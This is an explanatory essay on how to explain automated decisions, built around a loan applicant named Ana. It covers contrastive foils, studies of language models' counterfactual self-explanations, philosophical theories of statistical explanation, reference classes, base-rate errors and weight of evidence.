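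People make such choices without formal definitions. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, they rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and they are good at picking one or two causes from a very large number. In 1986 Hilton and Ben Slugoski argued that people tend to pick whatever is abnormal. Most of the lender's applicants have debts and all have incomes, but few have missed a payment. The missed payment is therefore probably the natural answer to a plain "Why was I refused?", even before anyone asks Ana about her foil.

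It is poor advice, though, because Ana can't go back and pay on time. Similarly, a medical search may report that a man of 60 would be at low risk of heart disease if he were 45. Constraints can rule out such results. ReasonX lets the user state them as inequalities. Ana might specify that her missed payments can't fall and that her income can't rise by more than 3 this year. The software then searches only the changes that meet these limits. She would learn that cutting her debts to 8 is enough, or that she could cut them to 10 if her income reached 33.

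Constraints help when Ana asks what she can do, but they can hide the reason the lender refused her. If the lender's software leaves out inputs that applicants can't change, it will leave out her missed payment, and she won't know to check that entry for a mistake. The lender needs two searches, one with the constraints and one without.

The constraints also don't account for how hard each change is to make. Paying off 4,000 of debt takes 4,000 in cash, and a raise of 6,000 may require a new job, but the distances in the table don't reflect this. When several changes are about equally near, the lender could list them and let Ana choose, since she knows which is easiest for her.

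The lender should run the altered application through the model before showing it to her. An income of 36 puts her exactly at the cutoff, where a small rounding error could turn the promised approval into another refusal, so it would be safer to quote 37. The check also matters because some methods don't search the model itself. ReasonX works on decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no tests. To explain another kind of model, it needs a tree that imitates that model, and its answers may be wrong where the two differ.

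### Where the foil comes from

A designer can let the user state the foil, use the model's second choice, or predict what people would have chosen.

Merhout and Inclezan's software schedules hospital nurses and lets the user ask about any assignment in the schedule. The foil is that the assignment didn't happen. The software gives schedules penalty points, for example 3 for ignoring a nurse's preference and 5 plus the shortfall for leaving a shift understaffed. To answer a question, it works out what would go wrong without the assignment. If the user asks why a nurse called Zelda works the day shift, the answer is that she prefers it and any other shift would incur a penalty. The user only has to ask, but "not the day shift" covers evenings, nights and days off. A supervisor who is short of staff at night wants to know why Zelda isn't working nights, and an answer about her preference doesn't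 compare it with that shortage.

Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, asks users for more precise foils. His software explains plans for systems such as vehicles and generators, which combine continuous change with separate actions. The user can ask why the plan contains one action and not another, why an action doesn't come later, or why it is there. The software adds the user's alternative to the planning problem as a requirement, plans again, and compares the new plan with the original on measures such as duration and number of steps. "Your way would take ten minutes longer" is a complete contrastive explanation. If no plan meets the user's requirement, that is the explanation, but it needs proof, because a planner can fail to find a plan that exists. No procedure can determine in every case whether a plan exists for systems of this kind, so Sarwar adds a check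 that can rule out plans within set limits.

Users can't always name a foil, and asking for one interrupts them. The model's second choice can serve as the foil instead, and it is available without asking. In a yes-or-no decision like Ana's, it is always the opposite answer. When there are many possible outputs, it may be one that no person would have thought of.

### Predicting the foil: an experiment

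In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the foil instead. Participants in their experiment read about an invented person and chose the best of seven exercises for that person. Natalie, for example, is 62 and not very active. She wants stronger muscles and more flexibility, and she likes indoor group activities. Many people would choose resistance training for her, but the AI suggests pilates.

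The researchers built two scoring models with the same structure. Both rate an exercise by how well its intensity, benefits and setting suit the person, but they weight these factors differently. For the expert model, a kinesiologist compared 322 pairs of exercises across 12 invented people. For the human model, 20 online workers each chose exercises for 5 people without help, and the researchers fitted the weights to these 100 choices. On choices not used to fit it, the human model predicted which of two exercises a worker would prefer 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Workers often disagreed, so a single model of the average person could not do much better.

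The foil was the human model's top choice, or its second choice if the AI had suggested the top one. The software multiplied each factor by the expert weights, then subtracted the foil's figures from those of the AI's suggestion, as with Ana and her neighbours. It kept only the factors on which the two exercises differed, and GPT-4 turned the result into prose. Natalie's explanation mentioned that resistance training may build more muscle, then gave flexibility as the reason for pilates. It left out intensity and setting.

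Buçinca and colleagues also compared their foils with the AI's second choice across 1,000 invented people, and the two matched 63% of the time. Using the second choice as the foil would therefore have meant explaining a different contrast in more than a third of cases.

The analysis covered 628 of the 800 people recruited online. Everyone answered 5 questions alone, then 14 questions in one of five conditions, then 5 more alone. One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's suggestion with a one-sided explanation, which listed everything in its favour. The other three groups saw contrastive explanations, each with a different foil: the predicted one, a random exercise, or the participant's own choice, made before seeing any advice. The AI was wrong on 4 of the 14 questions by design.

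| Condition | Correct answers afterwards, without AI | Wrong AI suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice | 43% | 59% |
| Contrast with the predicted foil | 47% | 58% |

The percentages for later answers are adjusted for how well each participant did at the start. The group with the predicted foil learned more than the group with one-sided explanations (p = 0.02, d = 0.35), by about 0.4 of a question out of 5. It was not detectably less accurate during the assisted questions, getting 56% right compared with 58% for the group with one-sided explanations. Participants without AI got 31% right.

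The experiment gives weaker support to the idea that the foil has to match what the user thinks. The contrastive explanations were shorter than the one-sided ones and put two options side by side, and either feature could have helped people learn. Explanations with a random foil kept both features, so they are the right comparison. The predicted foil did better than the random one, but the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that a random exercise from their list was often fairly sensible, which would shrink the gap. The gap could be larger in medicine, where a random treatment might be absurd.

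The results are harder to reconcile with the theory when the foil was the participant's own choice. That foil was exactly right, yet this group did no better than the group with the predicted foil, and its lead over the group with one-sided explanations was not significant. Participants who had already chosen the AI's suggestion saw a one-sided explanation, because there was nothing to contrast, and that may have weakened the effect. This group also felt less competent, less free and less connected to the AI than the group with the predicted foil. Asking people for their foil is the most reliable way to learn it, but they may react badly if the software responds by telling them why they were wrong.

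Contrastive explanations did not protect participants from bad advice. When the AI was wrong, every group followed it more than half the time, and participants with AI got 14% of those questions right, against 29% for people working alone. The study's design made this likely. When the AI erred, it suggested the answer that the human model ranked first, and the foil was the answer ranked second, so participants were comparing two wrong answers. A contrast that included the right answer might have worked better, as might a display of several candidates with the evidence for each.

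The researchers removed people who scored under 20% from the groups with AI but not from the group without it. This probably biases comparisons with the no-AI group in the AI's favor, but not the comparison between predicted foils and one-sided explanations. People who like to weigh opposing views gained more from the predicted foil, getting 52% right afterwards against 42% for the rest. Everyone took the final test within minutes of the practice, so the study didn't measure whether the learning lasted.

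Showing people a foil can also make them more likely to choose it. When participants rejected the AI's suggestion, those who had seen a foil were more likely to pick that exercise than people who had seen only a one-sided explanation. This happened about as often with random foils as with predicted ones. A lender should therefore be careful about mentioning alternatives the applicant hasn't raised. If it tells Ana why it refused her "rather than charging you a higher rate", she may well conclude that a higher rate was available.

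### Counterfactuals that language models write about themselves

When a language model makes the decision, there is no short formula to solve. The lender could ask the model what would have changed its answer and would get a fluent reply. Researchers test such replies by making the suggested change and running the same model on the altered input.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, did this with seven open models on tasks that included invented loan decisions, judging the mood of short texts and school mathematics. In one example, Llama 3.1 70B correctly calculated that a parcel weighed 16 pounds. The researchers then asked it to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25. It changed one quantity from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. When given the revised problem as a new question, it answered 26. On the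 mathematics problems, most models reached the target answer less than 10% of the time. Results on the other tasks were better but varied widely.

They also found that when the models could still see the earlier conversation, they hit the target much more often in mathematics, while on other tasks the rate rose or fell depending on the model. A fair test uses a new conversation, because an applicant who pays off some debt and applies again next month won't bring the old one with her.

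A change can pass this test and still be useless if it is far larger than necessary. To measure this, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked seven models to make simple yes-or-no predictions about income, house prices and heart disease, each based on two to four inputs. They had the models judge every possible combination of inputs, so they knew the smallest change that would work.

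When simply asked for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave one that changed the prediction, and OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time. But o3's changes to the house data overshot the smallest sufficient change by an average of 42% of the data's full span. Asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it gave the largest house in the data 46% of the time, with 5 bedrooms, 4 bathrooms, 4 floors and 10,000 square feet. This is like telling Ana that she would have got the loan with an income of 110 and no debts. She would believe it, but it wouldn't tell her how close she came to getting the loan.

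Mayne and colleagues then asked the models for the smallest change that would work, and explained how they would measure its size. The models now often proposed changes too small to alter the prediction. On the income task, the share that worked fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, only 15% were exactly the smallest sufficient change. An applicant who made a change that was too small would be rejected again.

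Poor arithmetic doesn't account for this, since o3 never made a mistake when the researchers asked it to compare distances. Random variation doesn't either. When the researchers reworded the income task in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its failed counterfactuals failed every time. They also read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's chains of reasoning, which treated the task as a puzzle about some other model and never included a prediction of how DeepSeek-R1 itself would judge the altered house. Instructing it to make that prediction raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

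Larger models are better at editing a text so that their own prediction changes. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten open models on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. On the reviews, the smallest Llama model's edits changed its prediction 4% of the time, averaged over three ways of prompting, and the largest model's did so 89% of the time. Each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points.

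The researchers also tried asking each model to list the words behind its verdict before editing them. This usually made the edits smaller and brought them closer to the words that human readers had marked as important. Compared with a plain request, however, the success rate rose in only 11 of the 20 combinations of model and task and fell in the other 9, including both tasks for each of the three largest Qwen models. A lender that judged the explanations by how sensible they looked would have preferred this method even though it did not reliably raise the success rate.

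Kalyvas and colleagues call an edit faithful if it changes the verdict, which is an easy test to pass. In one of their examples, a film described as "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". That edit would change the verdict of any competent classifier, so it doesn't reveal which words the classifier being explained relied on.

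None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. The trend with model size suggests that newer models' edits will change their verdicts more often. It is less certain that the edits will be the right size, because Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and how well it sizes its edits.

Training may help models predict which changes to a prompt would change their answers. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built software that finds odd behaviour in a model's answers to real users, proposes a cause, edits the prompt to test it, and collects 30 new answers to each edited version. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of random-number code in 26 of 30 answers. After the software renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in one of 30. The researchers used thousands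 of these experiments to train models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models' predictions improved substantially, including on prompts from a new source and on a different kind of test. Training them to explain their behaviour in open-ended prose gave mixed results.

As Karvonen and colleagues say, anyone who can run an edit doesn't need a prediction of its result. A lender can have the language model suggest a change to Ana's application, submit the altered application several times in new conversations, and test smaller changes the same way. It can then show her the smallest change that reliably leads to approval. A full investigation with Karvonen and colleagues' software includes 5 to 15 such experiments and costs one or two dollars.

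## Building a statistical explanation

The lender could instead tell Ana that about 35 of every 100 applicants with her score repay. Producing this figure takes only counting, but philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether such figures explain anything. The lender can also choose among several true figures, each of which would give Ana a different idea of her position.

### Whether a statistic explains

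John Jones has a streptococcal infection, takes penicillin and recovers quickly. Carl Hempel would explain this with an argument: almost all such infections clear up quickly after penicillin, and Jones took penicillin, so his quick recovery was to be expected. Under Hempel's inductive-statistical model, an explanation is good to the extent that it makes the outcome highly probable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*. So if fewer than half of patients recovered quickly on penicillin, the drug could not explain Jones's recovery. Hempel argued in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* that these explanations are a distinct type, not failed deductions, since some statistical laws are basic in quantum theory.

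Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, replied that high probability is the wrong test. Suppose Jones takes vitamin C for a cold and is well within a week. Almost all colds clear up within a week of taking vitamin C, so the argument has the same form as the one about penicillin. But almost all colds clear up within a week without vitamin C too, so taking it doesn't explain the recovery. Salmon's other example is a patient whose neurosis improves under psychoanalysis. Many such patients improve, but so do many who have no treatment, so the improvement rate under psychoanalysis explains nothing until someone compares it with the rate without treatment.

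Salmon therefore required relevance. A factor C is statistically relevant to an outcome B within a group A if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

that is, if knowing about the factor changes the probability. To explain a single case, one gives the rate for the whole group, divides the group into subgroups with different rates until no further factor would change them, and says which subgroup the case belongs to.

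Suppose Ana's lender made 1,000 loans before it adopted its model and knows how each one ended. Borrowers repaid 600. Of the 200 borrowers with one missed payment on their record, 90 repaid and 110 did not. Ben, who defaulted, and Cara, who repaid, were both among the 200. On Hempel's account, the missed payment barely explains Ben's default, which it made 55% probable, and can't explain Cara's repayment, which had a probability of 45%. On Salmon's account, the same facts explain both outcomes, provided that no other factor divides the 200 into groups with different repayment rates. Those facts are that Ben and Cara each had a missed payment, and that a missed payment lowers the repayment rate from 60% to 45%. Salmon accepted this consequence, though he knew that many people would find it odd.

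Genetics gives his side some support. Two parents who each carry one copy of gene A and one of gene B have a 25% chance of producing a child with two copies of A. When they do, the parents' genes surely explain the child's, even though the outcome was improbable.

Relevance doesn't distinguish causes from symptoms. A sudden fall in a barometer makes a storm much more likely but doesn't cause it. Salmon addressed this with a test he called screening off. Once we know that air pressure has fallen across the region, the barometer reading no longer changes the probability of a storm, but the fall in pressure still changes it even when we know the reading. The pressure therefore screens off the barometer and belongs in the explanation in its place.

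The test removes many false explanations, but it can't always identify the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if B causes both A and C, the pattern of statistical relevance can be the same as if A caused B and B caused C. Salmon later gave up trying to define explanation in purely statistical terms and turned to causal processes.

### The bag of red balls

Miller's survey of research on explanation, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, makes a more practical objection, that people want causes. In an example it takes from Josephson and Josephson, someone draws a ball from a bag of red balls and asks, "Why is this ball red?" "Because all the balls in the bag are red" is a poor answer, and "Because someone painted it red" is a better one. The survey adds the example of a student who asks why she got 50% on an exam. Hearing that most of the class got about 50%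 won't satisfy her. She would rather know why most of the class got that score, and would most like to know what she got wrong.

The objection counts against Salmon as well as Hempel. Coming from this bag makes the ball certain to be red, which meets Hempel's test. It is also relevant to the ball being red, since balls in general come in many colours, and that meets Salmon's test. But the answer still leaves out what made the ball red.

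However, the same sentence answers other questions well. Miller notes that it explains why we *drew* a red ball, because the contents of the bag determined what we could draw. Before the draw, it also fully answers "How likely am I to get a red one?" And for someone in the next room who hears that the ball was red and wonders whether to believe it, the sentence is very strong evidence.

Ana's questions differ in the same way. If she asks why the lender refused her, "35 of every 100 people with your score repay" leaves out what gave her that score, leaving her in the same position as the student with 50%. If she asks why the lender refuses people with her score, the figure is a good answer, because the lender set its cutoff to exclude borrowers who will probably not repay. If she asks how likely she is to repay, or whether to believe the model's estimate, she needs a frequency, and a list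 of causes would not replace it.

### Chance outcomes and contrast

A lender might try to use a statistic to answer a contrastive question, such as why Ben defaulted rather than repaying. Philosophers disagree about whether this is possible when the outcome is a matter of chance.

In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis held that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. Like Lipton, he thought that explaining why one event happened rather than another means citing only the parts of its history that the other would not have shared. An atom of radon-222 has a 50% chance of decaying within 3.825 days. If it decays, its history up to that moment is the same as it would have been if it had survived. Lewis concluded that we can explain why the atom decayed by describing how it became unstable, but we can never explain why it decayed rather than survived.

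In *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, Hitchcock (1999) called this compromise untenable, arguing that if chance events have explanations at all, they also have contrastive ones. On his account, a factor is relevant to "Why E rather than A?" if, given that either E or A happened, it changes the probability of E. Ben's missed payment meets this condition because it raises the probability of default from 40% to 55%.

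In *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, Sober identifies a weakness in this condition. Anything that changes the probability of E relative to A also changes that of A relative to E, so the missed payment would be just as relevant to why Cara repaid rather than defaulted. Sober also requires an explanation to describe what caused the outcome and to make that outcome more probable than the alternative. If 20% of the balls in an urn are green and the rest are red, the urn's contents explain why someone drew a green ball rather than a purple one, but not why they drew green rather than red. By this standard, the missed payment might explain Ben's default, if it was a cause, but it can't explain Cara's repayment.

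Sober's condition seems the safest for a lender to adopt, because it stops a single statistic from being used to explain whichever outcome occurs. But loans are probably not much like radon, since Ben may have lost his job, or Cara may have had help from her family. The lender doesn't know what further divides the 200 borrowers, and if Ben asks why he defaulted when Cara didn't, it should admit that it can't tell from its records.

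A language model's output is closer to a true chance event, because the model usually picks each word partly at random. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiment, the parameter names explain why Gemma 3 27B usually misread the line of random-number code, but not why it avoided the mistake in four of its 30 answers.

### Choosing the quantity

The lender first has to decide whether its number will measure an outcome frequency or the effect of a factor. An outcome frequency is how often something happened in a group, such as the 45% of borrowers with one missed payment who repaid. The effect of a factor is the difference it makes. In the model, Ana's missed payment lowers her estimated chance of repaying by 20 percentage points, from 55% to 35%.

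The model's confidence is the 35% it calculates for Ana. Its track record is how often borrowers given that estimate repay. The two match only if the model is well calibrated, which the 35% alone can't show. The lender can measure the track record by running the model on old applications, provided it uses loans that weren't used to train the model, since the match will otherwise look better than it is.

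### Choosing the reference class

Suppose 40 of the 1,000 past borrowers had scores close to Ana's, and 14 of them repaid. The lender now has three true figures for "people like you".

| Figure | Reference class | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (600 of 1,000) | All past borrowers | "How do your loans usually turn out?" |
| 45% (90 of 200) | Borrowers with one missed payment | "How do people with one missed payment do?" |
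| 35% (14 of 40) | Borrowers with scores close to Ana's | "How likely is someone in my position to repay?" |

A lender could, without lying, quote 60% to encourage Ana to borrow or 35% to end the conversation.

Salmon's teacher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. He recognized that these two aims conflict, because a narrower class contains fewer cases to count. Salmon proposed using the broadest class that is homogeneous, meaning that no further factor would divide it into parts with different rates. An estimate of a man's chance of living another ten years should take account of his age, his job as a steeplejack and his advanced lung cancer, but not his eye colour or licence plate number, because dividing the class by these would leave less data without changing the rate.

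This rules out 60% as the answer to Ana's question about her own position, since missed payments divide the 1,000. Choosing between 45% and 35% is harder because the two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Not everyone with a score like Ana's has missed a payment. For example, an applicant with an income of 22, debts of 12 and no missed payments also scores −0.6. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, define the individual reference class problem as this situation, in which a person belongs to two such classes with different rates.

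The lender can test for screening off by taking the borrowers with scores close to Ana's and comparing those who had missed a payment with those who hadn't. If about 35% of each group repaid, the score already reflects whatever the missed payment indicates, and 35% is the figure to quote. If only 25% of those with a missed payment repaid, the model gives missed payments too little weight, and 25% is the better figure for Ana. However, 40 borrowers may be too few to show which is the case.

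Sometimes there are no data for the class one wants. Roth and Tolbert describe a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 10 paid. Ten of the spectators are Boy Scouts, and 9 of those paid. Three are Canadians, and 2 of those paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout. The chance that he failed to pay is 99%, 10% or 33%, depending on whether he is classed as a spectator, a Boy Scout or a Canadian, and the percentages give no reason to prefer one class. But the counts are enough to work out that Alfred paid. Nine Boy Scouts and 2 Canadians make 11, but only 10 people paid, so someone who paid must be both a Boy Scout and a Canadian, and only Alfred is both. A lender that publishes its counts gives people a chance to make such inferences.

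A poor choice of reference class can also insult people. The historian John Hope Franklin, who was black, was walking through his Washington club when a white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Most of the club's attendants were black and few of its members were, so race did predict who worked there. But all the attendants wore uniforms, and Franklin didn't. Roth and Tolbert use the incident to show how a true frequency can support a stereotype when a better reference class is obvious. A lender would make the same mistake if it had Ana's own record but quoted her the repayment rate for her neighbourhood.

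Roth and Tolbert argue that having thousands of predictions helps with these difficulties. Suppose two models fit all the lender's statistics equally well, but one gives a certain 500 people a 35% chance of repaying and the other gives them 55%. Those 500 people are a reference class. If 180 of them repay, the rate is 36%, which refutes the second model for this group, so the lender can correct that model. By repeating this, the lender can reduce the share of people about whom two well-supported models disagree substantially. But the method checks only averages, so it can't establish that 35% is the one correct probability for Ana.

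The same difficulty arises in medicine. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that doctors can't avoid it by treating a patient's probability as a degree of belief instead of a property of the patient, because they still need to know which facts should constrain that belief.

### Comparison, format and uncertainty

Salmon's vitamin C example is a reason never to give a rate alone. "Of borrowers with one missed payment, 45% repaid" sounds bad, but it would be good news if only 30% of everyone else did. Since 600 borrowers repaid in all and 90 of them had one missed payment, 510 of the other 800 repaid, or 64%. The missed payment goes with a drop of 19 points. (The 800 include a few people who missed several payments, so the gap from a clean record is probably a little wider.)

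A bare count is even worse, because it isn't evidence about Ana until she knows how many people it comes from. "We have had 110 defaults by people with one missed payment" sounds like strong evidence against her, but the lender has also had 290 defaults by everyone else. Judged by these counts alone, a missed payment would seem to make a borrower safer. The rates show the opposite, since 110 of the 200 people with one missed payment defaulted (55%), compared with 290 of the other 800 (36%).

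The format of a statistic can also change the reader's impression. The missed payment is associated with 19 more defaults per 100 borrowers, or a default rate about 50% higher. Both are correct, but a reader who sees only "50% higher" can't tell whether the rate rose from 36% to 55% or from 2% to 3%. The lender should give the default rates with and without a missed payment.

The explanation should also indicate how far to trust the figure. A common way is to give a 95% interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. For 600 of 1,000 borrowers, the interval runs from 57% to 63%. For 90 of 200, it runs from 38% to 52%, and for 14 of 40, from about 22% to just over 50%. The last interval includes the lender's cutoff, so these 40 loans alone can't show that the true rate for people with Ana's score is below the cutoff. The model's estimate of 35% uses many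 more loans, but it depends on the formula being right. None of these intervals accounts for changes since the lender made the loans, such as a rise in unemployment.

### How readers go wrong

In a 1973 experiment, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave people short descriptions of men drawn from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers. Some participants read that the group included 30 engineers and others that it included 70, yet both gave nearly the same probability that a given man was an engineer. They judged by the description and largely ignored the base rate.

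Ana's lender could easily cause this error. Of the 400 borrowers who defaulted, 110 had one missed payment, or 27.5%. Of the 600 who repaid, 90 did, or 15%. A missed payment is therefore about 1.8 times as common among defaulters, so its weight of evidence favours default. A reader who looked only at the ratio would put the chance of default at about 65%. The correct method multiplies the ratio by the odds of default before anyone looks at the record:

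(400 / 600) × (27.5 / 15) = 110 / 90

This gives 55%. At a lender where only 5% of borrowers default, the same ratio would give about 9%. So a borrower with the same missed payment can be likely to default at one lender and unlikely to at another.

A second error is to confuse a probability with its inverse. "Of our defaulters, 27.5% had one missed payment" is easy to misread as "27.5% of people with one missed payment default". The true default rate for that group is twice as high. For rare outcomes the gap can be very large, which is why this error is discussed so often in medical testing.

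Psychologists have tried to correct both errors with natural frequencies, which are counts from a single group that preserve the base rate. In a standard problem, 10 of every 1,000 women have breast cancer. Eight of those 10 test positive, and so do 95 of the 990 women without cancer. Of the 103 women who test positive, 8 have cancer, so a woman who tests positive has about an 8% chance of having it. When Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave people problems like this in 1995, participants reached the right answer by the right method 16% of the time with percentages and 46% of the time with natural frequencies.

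Later research found a similar benefit but lower scores. When Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs combined 35 articles in 2017, people answered correctly about 4% of the time with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. Most people still got the answer wrong with natural frequencies, and a 2018 study by Patrick Weber and colleagues found that many participants had turned the frequencies back into probabilities before trying to solve the problem.

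These experiments test whether people can combine several numbers, but the lender can do that for Ana. It should tell her that 110 of the 200 borrowers with one missed payment defaulted, rather than leave her to work this out from the rates among defaulters and repayers. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* describes supporting evidence from Tania Lombrozo, whose participants tended to explain a patient's symptoms with a single disease even when two separate diseases were more likely. Giving them the base rate of each disease weakened this preference, and giving them the combined probability weakened it further.

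Better formats don't prevent a third error, reading a correlation as a cause. Ana may conclude from the 19-point gap that missing a payment makes people default, or that getting the entry removed from her record would make her a safer borrower. But losing a job can cause both a missed payment and a default, in which case the missed payment is a symptom, like the barometer. A missed payment on her record does cause the model to lower its estimate. If Ana gets a mistaken entry corrected, her estimated chance of repaying rises from 35% to 55% and the lender approves the loan, but her income, debts and actual ability to repay don't change. The lender should therefore say "our estimate would rise to 55%" and avoid "you would be more likely to repay".

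A full answer to Ana's question about her chances is still short: "Of 40 past borrowers with scores close to yours, 14 repaid, compared with 600 of 1,000 among all our borrowers. Forty is a small number, so the true rate for people with your score could be anywhere from about 22% to 50%. These figures don't show what caused borrowers to repay or default."

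## Showing rival hypotheses with the evidence for and against each

A contrastive answer identifies what made the difference in Ana's case, and a statistical answer gives the rate at which borrowers like her repay. An explanation can do some of both by listing two or more hypotheses, such as "Ana will repay" and "Ana will default", and showing how strongly each piece of evidence favours one over another. This form suits people who still have to make a judgment, such as a loan officer who must confirm or overrule the refusal.

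### How explaining a hypothesis changes belief

Research in psychology supports naming a rival hypothesis. In 1977 Lee Ross and colleagues had people read the case histories of psychiatric patients and write down why some later event, such as a suicide, might have happened. Explaining the event led participants to think it more likely, even though they knew it was hypothetical.

*Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review by Derek Koehler, found the same effect across many experiments. Koehler proposes that people who explain a hypothesis temporarily assume it is true and check how well it fits the evidence. Meanwhile, they look for and interpret evidence with that hypothesis in mind and neglect the alternatives. On this account, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true will raise their confidence in it. Reading a lender's reasons for expecting a default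 could well be such a task, though writing an explanation probably has a stronger effect than reading one. Tešić and Hahn's summary of later research similarly states that providing an explanation for an event increases confidence in it.

The best-known remedy is to consider the opposite. *Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested it in two experiments, one on how people who already hold a view on a social issue judge new evidence about it, and the other on how people test an impression of someone's personality. Some participants received instructions to consider the opposite possibility, while others worked with materials that made it more noticeable. Both methods reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. People apparently need a specific alternative to think about. However, the bias in the first experiment may be less common than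 psychologists then thought. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* reports that mixed evidence only infrequently pushes people from a moderate view to a more extreme one.

The alternative doesn't have to be the opposite of the original hypothesis. In the first of three studies in *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) gave students information about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter. It included four answers from each to a test of whether they preferred risky or cautious actions. Both had given two risky and two cautious answers, so the data showed no relationship between risk-taking and success. Some students then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, others why they might make worse ones, and others why there might be no relationship. Another group explained two of these possibilities, and a control group did arithmetic. Everyone then rated the true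 relationship from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), with 7 meaning none.

The control group's average was 8.2. Students who explained only why risk-takers do better averaged 10.1, and those who explained only why risk-takers do worse averaged 5.9. Explaining two possibilities removed the effect. Those groups averaged between 8.2 and 8.9, whichever pair they explained and in whichever order, and none differed significantly from the control group. When these students gave reasons for their ratings, they were as likely to mention a relationship they hadn't explained as one they had. This suggests that explaining a second possibility prompts people to think of others.

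But it did not make them accurate. The correct rating was 7, and both the control group and the students with two explanations stayed above it, presumably because they already believed that firefighters need to take risks. A rival hypothesis can undo an explanation's influence without correcting the reader's original belief. A loan officer who already thinks that people with missed payments never repay will need to see their repayment rate as well as a rival hypothesis.

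The rival hypothesis also has to be plausible. In their third study, Hirt and Markman found that the benefit depended on how plausible participants thought the alternative was, so adding a hypothesis that nobody would believe won't help a lender's staff. Experts can benefit from the exercise too. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that listing arguments against a suggested figure reduced its influence on experts' estimates. But having several good explanations may make people feel that they need no more data. Litchfield and Fan (2007) found signs of this in *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation*, where they asked people to explain thefts by staff at a burger chain.

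### Weight of evidence

To show how strongly a fact favours one hypothesis, the lender can use the weight of evidence, a measure that the statistician I. J. Good developed. For evidence e and a hypothesis h, the formula is

weight of e for h = ln [ P(e | h) / P(e | not h) ]

A positive weight favours h, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of 0 means that the evidence is equally probable either way. The weight is also the amount by which the evidence changes the log-odds of h, which is the logarithm of the probability that h is true divided by the probability that it is false:

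log-odds after the evidence = log-odds before + weight

Before anyone looks at Ana's record, the log-odds of repayment are ln(600/400), or 0.41. One missed payment was on the records of 15% of repayers and 27.5% of defaulters, so its weight for repayment is ln(0.15/0.275), or −0.61, and its weight for default is +0.61. Adding it to the starting value gives

0.41 − 0.61 = −0.20

which converts to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^0.20), or 45%, the same rate that counting gave. In words, the loan officer could read: "60% of our borrowers repay. A missed payment is nearly twice as common among those who default as among those who repay, which brings the estimate down to 45%." Without the 60%, readers might neglect the base rate.

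Ana's scoring model is also a sum of log-odds, but it subtracts 0.8 for a missed payment instead of 0.61. The two numbers differ mostly because they have different baselines. The weight of −0.61 is the change from knowing nothing about Ana's record to knowing about the missed payment, while the model's figure is the difference between one missed payment and none. Among the other 800 borrowers, nearly all of whom had a clean record, 510 repaid and 290 defaulted, so their log-odds were 0.56. The drop from 0.56 to −0.20 is 0.77 when calculated from unrounded values, close to the model's 0.8.

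The comparison can change whether a fact seems to count for or against someone. Ana's income adds 3.0 to her score compared with having no income. But if an income of 30 is more common among defaulters than among repayers, its weight of evidence for repayment is negative. The lender should say which comparison it is making.

With three or more hypotheses, "not h" covers all the hypotheses other than h. Suppose a doctor thinks Covid, influenza and pneumonia are equally likely, and that 60% of patients with Covid, 60% with influenza and 20% with pneumonia have a sore throat. Among patients without Covid, the rate is then 40%, the average of 60% and 20%, so a sore throat has a weight of ln(60/40), or +0.41, for Covid. The same calculation gives +0.41 for influenza. A display of these weights would correctly show the sore throat as evidence for both diseases, but this would not help the doctor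 choose between them. To answer "Why Covid rather than influenza?", the software should compare those two directly. The ratio is then 60/60, which gives a weight of 0.

### When pieces of evidence overlap

Adding the weights of several facts is correct only if the facts are independent under each hypothesis. Knowing one fact must not change the probability of another, either among borrowers who repay or among borrowers who default.

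Suppose Ana's file also shows a late fee, which her bank charges after every missed payment and at no other time. The fee is as common in each group as a missed payment, so its weight is also −0.61. Adding both weights to the starting value gives −0.81, or a 31% chance of repayment. But the right answer is still 45%, because the fee adds no new information and including its weight counts the missed payment twice.

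The correct method is to calculate the second weight only among people for whom the first fact is already true. Every borrower with a missed payment has a late fee, whether or not they later repaid, so the ratio is 1 and the fee's weight is 0. Real cases are usually less clear-cut. Someone who loses their job may miss a payment, run up debts and report a lower income, and adding three separately calculated weights would exaggerate what is largely one piece of bad news.

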